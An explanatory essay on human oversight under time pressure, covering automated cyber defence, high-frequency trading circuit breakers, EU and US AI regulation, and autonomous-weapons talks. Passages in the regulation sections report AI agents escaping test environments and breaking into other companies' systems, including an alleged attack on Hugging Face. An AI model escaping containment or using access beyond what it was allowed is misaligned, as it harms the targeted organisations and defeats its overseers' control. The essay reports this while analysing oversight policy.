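The emergency gives little support to the claim that people are too slow to defend networks. People decided within hours to take their sites offline, which protected the sites before there was any patch for an automatic system to install. The longest delay was the two years in which the bugs went unfixed because they were mistakenly judged harmless.

But defenders may have escaped mainly because the attack was difficult. Greig (2026) reports in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that on 23 October dozens of experts said most publicly available exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. A flaw that was easier to exploit might have let attackers into thousands of sites before their owners heard about it. Closing a site also has drawbacks, and Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted.

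### Whether human review ensures defeat

The Cipher Brief makes the military argument about cyber defence in its clearest form:

1. An attacker's AI can find a flaw and turn it into a weapon within minutes.
2. The defender's AI can find the same flaw and write a patch.
3. A person has to review the patch before anyone installs it, and that takes longer than the attack.
4. So human review is, in some situations, "the step that ensures we lose".

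The conclusion follows only if several other things are true. The defender has to know about the flaw, because otherwise there is no patch for a person to delay. If the defender's AI found the flaw before the attacker did, the defender may have enough time for a review.

The argument also requires that review be what makes the patch late. If an attack takes one hour, the company in the table patches too late with or without its hour of review, because testing and installation take three days. If software cut testing and installation to 30 minutes, the hour of review would make the patch late. The argument therefore becomes stronger as defenders automate the other steps. It is already plausible for a company that runs one modern web service and can update it in minutes, but not for a factory whose control system can go offline only during annual maintenance.

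Finally, the claim that competition erodes oversight applies to cyber defence only if a break-in means defeat. A ship hit by a missile may sink, but a company can still isolate a web server after an attacker breaks into it. Containing the break-in quickly makes it safer to take time reviewing a patch.

The Cipher Brief makes a better argument against reviews by people who don't understand what they approve. It cites Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who entered changes to US government cloud systems on behalf of engineers in China. Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access, but the escorts were often less skilled than the engineers and approved changes they didn't understand. Removing such a review would hardly reduce safety. Hiring escorts who could read the code would cost more, but they might catch a malicious change.

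The article recommends rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from those that could spread. It doesn't recommend full automation.

### Actions that defenders can and can't undo

An action is reversible if people can easily undo its effects when it proves mistaken. Isolating an office laptop from the network is usually reversible, because an analyst can reconnect it a few minutes later with little disruption to its user.

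A version of the earlier rule for when review is worthwhile applies here. Suppose 2 percent of alarms are real, waiting for a person raises a real intruder's chance of spreading through the network by 20 percentage points, and a spread costs $1 million. Waiting then costs an average of $4,000 per alarm (0.02 × 0.20 × $1 million). Acting at once means wrongly isolating a machine in the other 98 percent of cases.

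| Machine | Cost of one wrong isolation | Average cost of acting at once | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $50 | $49 | $4,000 |
| Server that runs a factory | $50,000 | $49,000 | $4,000 |

The company should let software isolate the laptop even though 49 out of 50 isolations would be mistakes. It should require a person to approve isolating the factory server unless the server's alarms become far more accurate. The physical action is the same in both cases, so a blanket rule allowing or banning automatic isolation would be wrong for one of them. For a machine that controls a patient's ventilator, a wrong isolation might be impossible to undo.

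Patches can also do damage that continues after they are withdrawn. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start, and technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone so quickly because it was meant to help detect new kinds of attack.

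A staged release would have kept most of the speed. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of those computers and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them and could have spared the rest. The other 99 percent would have lacked the new protection for that hour. The check in this case could be automatic, since software can easily detect a computer that stops responding.

Striking back at an attacker is much harder to undo, and it can hit the wrong party. In a 2014 interview with *Wired*, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden described MonsterMind, a programme he said the US National Security Agency was developing. It would detect foreign cyberattacks, block them automatically, and be able to strike back without human involvement. Snowden objected that attackers often work through other people's computers. Someone in China could make an attack appear to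 come from Russia, and the automatic response might disable a Russian hospital.

The public account of MonsterMind rests largely on Snowden's description, so it is weak evidence that the agency ever used such a system. His objection holds either way, but it applies only to firing back, not to blocking. Blocking hostile traffic protects the defender at once, and the defender can lift a mistaken block. Firing back adds little protection after a successful block, so a government can usually take days to find out who was responsible first. The exception would be an attack that kept spreading from one machine to new victims, where disabling that machine quickly might save them. Even then, asking its owner or internet provider to disconnect it would be less risky than attacking it.

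### What defenders automate now

Current practice mostly follows this distinction. Companies have long let software delete spam, quarantine suspicious files and block traffic from known hostile addresses. Phones and web browsers commonly install security updates automatically. Microsoft's Defender, a widely used security product, can isolate a device or disable a user's account when it detects an ongoing attack with high confidence, and administrators can exempt machines and reverse these actions. This is pre-authorisation, with a human supervisor on the loop.

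Defenders more often require a person to approve actions that could stop the business, such as shutting down a payment system or updating the software that runs a factory. It is generally illegal for a private company to retaliate against someone else's computer.

Attackers don't have these constraints. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose AI crashes a stranger's server loses only an attempt, while a defender whose AI crashes its own server suffers the kind of harm it was trying to prevent. This disadvantage gives defenders a reason to automate wherever a mistake would do little harm.

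In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, seven computer systems attacked one another's programs and patched their own for several hours without human help. A system lost points if its patch slowed or broke the program, so patching everything at once was a poor strategy. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human hackers and finished last.

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. So for many flaws, at least, writing the patch is no longer the slow part of fixing them. But the contest could check only whether a patch fixed the flaw and the program still passed its tests. It couldn't check whether the patch would break other software that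 relied on the old behaviour, such as a customer's billing system.

More patches also mean more for people to check. The Linux kernel project, whose software runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Spending 30 minutes checking each of a thousand patches would take a company 500 hours, or about a month's work for three full-time employees. Most companies use only some of the affected features, so they could use software to sort the patches and have staff check those that touch critical systems.

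### How many of the five conditions cyber defence meets

The duel between two ships met all five conditions under which keeping human approval puts a military at a disadvantage. Cyber defence meets some of them, depending on which action a person would have to approve.

| Condition | Containing an intruder | Installing a patch | Striking back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something outside the organisation sets the deadline | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
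| Lateness brings a large, irreversible loss | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| A rival's speed shortens the deadline | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Removing the person saves the time | Yes | Seldom | Yes, to little benefit |
| Nobody can slow both sides | Yes | Mostly | Yes, once it starts |

Defenders have some control over how quickly they must patch a vulnerable system, because they can disconnect it until the patch is ready. After the AISI results, the NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Reducing exposure matters most for power stations and factories. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) points out that many of their control systems can't be patched within three days. Their owners can still decide whether outsiders can reach those systems. Disconnecting a system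 gives its owner more time to respond, much as a radar aircraft does for a ship.

Losses vary as much as deadlines. A company with good backups can recover deleted files, but it can't make patients' records private again after a thief has copied them.

The case for removing human approval is strong for containing an intruder on an ordinary machine, because human investigation and approval take up most of the response time and mistakes are easy to undo. The case is weaker for patching and weakest for retaliation.

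Automatic retaliation would also allow something like the ships' duel in cyberspace. Suppose two states each had a system that retaliated immediately, and a criminal faked an attack by one state on the other. The victim's system would strike the supposed attacker, whose own system would then retaliate against a real attack. Both could do serious damage before either government learned about the forgery.

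## Whether an outside authority can slow every competitor

No one can stop two armies at once the way a stock exchange can stop its traders. Trading computers, like military ones, react to one another before any person can step in, but every trade on an exchange passes through the exchange's own machines. The exchange can therefore halt all trading at once, and a regulator can require it to do so.

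### The race for microseconds

Traders spend large sums to save tiny amounts of time. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes this spending to the way exchanges process orders. Futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago, while a fund that holds the same shares trades near New York. The two prices should move together, but news takes a few thousandths of a second to travel between the cities.

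1. A trader offers to sell a share of the fund for $100.00.
2. The futures price rises in Chicago, so the share is now worth $100.05.
3. Several fast traders see the change at almost the same moment and try to buy at $100.00, while the seller tries to cancel the offer.
4. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins.

The winner earns five cents for acting first on news that all the others also had. In 2010 a company opened a $300 million cable between the two cities that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. The typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit on each stayed about the same. The spending made the race faster without using up the profit, which Budish and colleagues estimated at about $75 million a year for this one trade.

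Ordinary market records don't show the whole race, because a message that arrives too late leaves no trace in them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used records that include the failed messages. They got them from the London Stock Exchange through a legal request under British financial law. The data cover nine weeks of 2015 and the shares of 350 large companies. For the hundred largest companies, they found that:

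- the average share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute;
- the winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second;
- races made up about 22 percent of trading volume;
- the average race was worth about £2.

A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, at least 25,000 times the usual winning margin. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. At £2 each, the races in those hundred shares would total about £27 million over a year of 250 trading days. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total for stock markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year. Investors hardly notice because the races cost them about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade.

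### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of high-speed trading lasted less than half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. All times are New York time.

1. By 2:30 pm, worries about European government debt had pushed prices down all day, and the offers to buy S&P 500 futures had shrunk by more than half.
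2. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
3. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. By 2:45 the futures had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes. In one spell of 14 seconds, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
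5. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The price steadied and began to recover.
6. Many firms had meanwhile stopped trading individual shares. Almost the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected anyone to accept, so some shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000.
7. By 3:00 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60 percent away from those before the crash.

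US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with placing fake orders that contributed to the fall, and researchers still disagree about how much effect those orders had.

Many firms had their own pauses, which stopped their programs so that staff could work out what was happening. Each pause made sense for the firm that used it, but together they left almost nobody to buy. A trader who doesn't understand the market can leave it for ten minutes, but the captain of ship B can't do the same with a missile on the way.

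### Circuit breakers and batch auctions

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far, too fast. The US stock market already had one during the flash crash of May 2010, but it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell about 9 percent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading so late in the day. US exchanges now have tighter limits.

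| What moves | Trigger | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | 7% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 index | 13% below | another 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 index | 20% below | rest of the day |
| One large company's share | Stuck for 15 seconds at a limit 5% above or below its recent average | 5 minutes |

The limits are wider for smaller companies. The two 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. The market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

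Circuit breakers can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price a fund while some of the shares in it were not trading. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The breaker closed the market twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and officials then suspended the rule. Many observers blamed the falls on investors who rushed to sell before a halt could trap them.

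A breaker interrupts a crash but leaves the reward for speed in place. Budish and colleagues proposed removing that reward by having exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and match them all at a single price. A trader who is 10 millionths of a second faster would benefit only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, a one-in-10,000 chance. Otherwise, all the fast traders' orders would arrive in the same batch and compete on price. Someone who offered $100.04 for the share in the example would beat someone who offered $100.00, so most of the five cents would go to the seller.

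Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) also argued in material sent to the US futures regulator that trading in batches would make small flash crashes less likely, because continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast.

Neither reform has a person approve each trade. A tenth of a second is still too short for that, and people control trading mostly through limits they set beforehand, a form of pre-authorisation. Trading in batches would only end the pressure to go even faster.

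An authority that can stop a race won't necessarily do so. Regulators could have required batches years ago, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among them about what to do, if anything. In 2020, Taiwan's exchange switched from batches every few seconds to continuous trading. A cost of 50 pence on £10,000 gives few investors a reason to complain, while the fastest firms have a great deal to lose from a change.

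### Which case AI companies resemble

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre points out that a market regulator can force competitors to cooperate when competition leaves them all worse off. States have no authority above them, so they have to arrange any such cooperation themselves.

AI companies are more like traders than like states, because governments can regulate them. A law requiring every developer to test for longer would delay them all equally, so none would fall behind the others by complying.

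But a market regulator has advantages besides authority. It can see what traders do, since the exchange records every message to within a few millionths of a second, and it can stop them without their help. AI developers train and test models in their own data centres, so a regulator relies mostly on what they report. Even a developer may not know what its models have done. California alleges that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only from Hugging Face.

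Mistakes are also easier to reverse on an exchange. The exchanges cancelled the absurdly priced trades of 2010 the same day, but nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Foreign rivals are the most awkward difference between AI development and stock trading, because a national regulator can bind all the competitors only when they are all within its reach. Anyone who wants to trade on a New York exchange has to follow its rules, wherever they live, but a Chinese developer can build a model without U.S. government approval. An American law that delayed only American companies would shorten their lead, though a country that is well ahead could still accept some delay.

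### What the European Commission can do

The European Union tries to regulate foreign AI companies by controlling access to its market. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models there, wherever they are based. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

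Losing access to the European market could cost a company far more than the fine. For a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, a fine capped at 3 percent of sales would be at most $1.5 billion. If a fifth of those sales were in Europe, losing the market would cost it $10 billion in sales a year. A company with few European customers would have much less to fear from either.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems. In October, The Next Web had reported that the Commission was asking both companies how they contained and tested their models. It also reported that some lawyers thought the law did not cover such tests.

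Those lawyers rely on an exemption in the Act for "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test stops being a laboratory exercise once an agent breaks into another company's computers. It could add that the Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those from development. The companies could reply that a real-world test has to be planned, and that nobody planned for the agents to get out.

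The text partly supports each side's reading. If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission could act only once a model was on sale, but a dangerous model could do its damage before then or without ever being sold. That would be a large gap for a regulator concerned about human oversight of AI research.

The AI Act also clearly exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So although the Commission can make OpenAI assess the risks of a chatbot, it has no authority over how a European army uses AI to choose targets.

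### The White House Accord

The US government has preferred promises from AI companies over regulation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

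The Accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The Accord has four layers: controls on the models, monitoring by the company's own staff, independent audits, and oversight by the board. It set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists those dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

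| By the end of | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | An in-house safety team, a contract with an outside auditor, and a public plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 2027 | Minimum standards of its own for those controls and, as an aim only, a compliance review by independent board members |

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The escaped agents accessed systems in this way, so the controls address a real problem. Shared dates also help, because no signatory has to pay for an auditor months before its rivals do.

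The promises are much weaker than their dates make them seem. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire one on 31 December and publish nothing for a year. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may want to keep the client. "Minimum internal standards" could mean six different standards, and the company in the greatest hurry could have the weakest.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. The Accord creates no legal penalty for a company that misses a deadline, though a company that falsely told customers it had met a deadline might be sued for deception. The European rules are legally binding, except where their exemptions apply.

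The Accord may still hold for a while, since the companies made their promises in public and the government is a large customer. It will be tested when a signatory has to delay a valuable release to keep its promise. Trump could help by refusing federal contracts to a company that broke its promise. However, Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, would have to want the slower, safer supplier, and as the Pentagon's technology chief he has also promised to match the AI industry's speed.

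### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have no customer or court that can hold them to a promise in this way. Their main forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-country treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

States met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially supported negotiating a legally binding protocol, to be finished by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted it within a year. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the talks continued informally. By Friday evening, the negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating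 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included a call for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Under the final decision, a group of experts is to report in 2028, and the resulting rules could be binding or optional.

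Russia was not the only country to resist binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Løvold wants a treaty and blames Russia and the United States for the lack of one, but the news reports that Stanciuc collects support his main points.

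The need for consensus would make agreement difficult even if countries had more goodwill. If each of 128 countries had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 28 percent (0.99¹²⁸).

Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to make them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this when they left the same forum and signed their own treaty in 1997. More than 150 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Such a treaty can change what many armies do, but it is least likely to hold where a country expects to fight an enemy that hasn't signed.

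### What a military circuit breaker would need

Scharre told Rodriguez, a podcast host, in October 2025 that a total ban on autonomous weapons was unrealistic. He favours circuit breakers to stop a fast war from spreading, but he also said that war has "no good way" to do what exchanges do. To copy an exchange's breaker, two militaries would need several things:

- **A trigger both can see.** Every trader sees the same share price. Two navies would have to agree on something like "more than ten missiles fired within a minute", and each might count differently.
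- **A way to halt both.** An exchange stops matching orders. A navy's weapons would have to stop themselves, on the orders of a government that might be losing.
- **An exception for defence.** Missiles already in the air don't stop for a pause, so Phalanx guns would have to keep firing at them.
- **Protection from a cheat.** A side that paused alone would need to survive until it discovered that the other had not.

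The last of these limits how long a pause can be. Suppose ships A and B agree to stop firing for five minutes so that their captains can talk. If A cheats at the start of the pause, its missile reaches B in 28 seconds. At a missile speed of 1,000 metres per second, the ships would have to be 300 km apart to give B the full five minutes. Navies that want time to talk in a crisis would therefore do better to agree beforehand on how far apart their ships should stay.

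A pause could also speed up an attack if commanders expected it. In 2016, Chinese investors hurried to sell before a trading halt, and a commander who expected a pause after the tenth missile might likewise fire a hundred at once. A trigger that neither side could predict would avoid this, but then neither side could check that the other had obeyed it.

Some simpler ways to slow competitors already exist. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments in 1963. In 1972 they agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other, and would signal when they manoeuvred close together. These agreements work before anyone fires, while people still have time to use them.

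A single state can also build in a pause. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not report an attack, because he reasoned that a real one would involve far more than five missiles. The alarm was false, and no agreement with the United States had required him to wait. Scharre asks what an AI would have done in his place. A government worried about how an AI would respond can keep a person in that job whatever its rivals do, provided it could still retaliate after the first missiles landed.

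### Why software limits are hard to verify

Arms control has usually dealt with things that inspectors can count. Scharre told Rodriguez that a country can compare its tanks and aircraft with a rival's, but can't easily tell whose drone software is better without fighting. Checking whether a person has to approve each shot is similarly difficult.

A drone that asks its operator before it fires looks identical from outside to one with that request switched off. Inspectors could read the software, but the owner would be reluctant to let them, since they might find weaknesses to exploit. Even if the inspectors found the required limit, the owner could send every drone a new version the day after they left. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy whole classes of missiles. Deleted software can be restored in seconds, without the factory and months of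 work needed to rebuild a missile.

A weapon's behaviour gives some evidence of whether a person approved a shot. If it returns fire in three-tenths of a second, almost certainly nobody approved that shot. But a ten-second delay doesn't prove that a person made the decision, because programmers can add a delay. Secure records of who approved what would be better evidence, and one proposal in the US Senate would have autonomous weapons record how they selected their targets. A rival would still have to trust that the records were complete, and would see them only after the shooting, if at all.

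States could instead limit things they can observe, such as how many armed drones they keep near a border, how far the drones can fly, or how large a warhead each one carries. Such limits would reduce the damage from a mistake and could leave more time to correct it, though they wouldn't guarantee human approval. A slowdown in building powerful AI may be easier to verify than a limit on weapons, if Katzke and Futerman are right that the necessary data centres would be hard to hide.

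### Reasons to expect restraint, and reasons to doubt it

States have restrained themselves without an authority above them. In 1995 the same convention that stalled in 2026 banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, and the United States, Russia and China joined the ban. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks of poison gas but didn't use it against one another on the battlefield, largely because they feared retaliation. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

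All three cases are encouraging, but none required states to give up much. Armies could disable soldiers without blinding them, and gas had given neither side a decisive advantage in the previous war. The nuclear agreement has no inspections and covers a decision that both presidents presumably wanted to keep for themselves anyway. The threat of retaliation also deters only breaches that the other side can recognise. Soldiers can tell that they have been gassed, but not whether a person approved a drone strike on them.

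Scharre argues for restraint on the grounds that rivals may both want to avoid a war that neither government ordered, even if each hopes the other's weapons will miss in battle. He recommends joint declarations, codes of conduct and more openness about how militaries test AI. He also thinks a state can show it is serious by spending money on testing, which is more convincing than a speech because of the expense. The American order of January 2026 to treat testing as a possible barrier to speed gives rivals the opposite impression. Scharre concedes that nobody can guarantee Russia and China would respond in good faith, but the United States would gain from reliable weapons even if they didn't.

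The war in Ukraine is the best reason to doubt that an outside authority could slow every competitor. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack without a link is more likely to hit its target. A rule requiring a person's approval until the last moment would make many of these drones useless when jammed, however much time the pilot had. Neither army is likely to accept such a rule while it is fighting, and neither could be sure that the other had accepted it.
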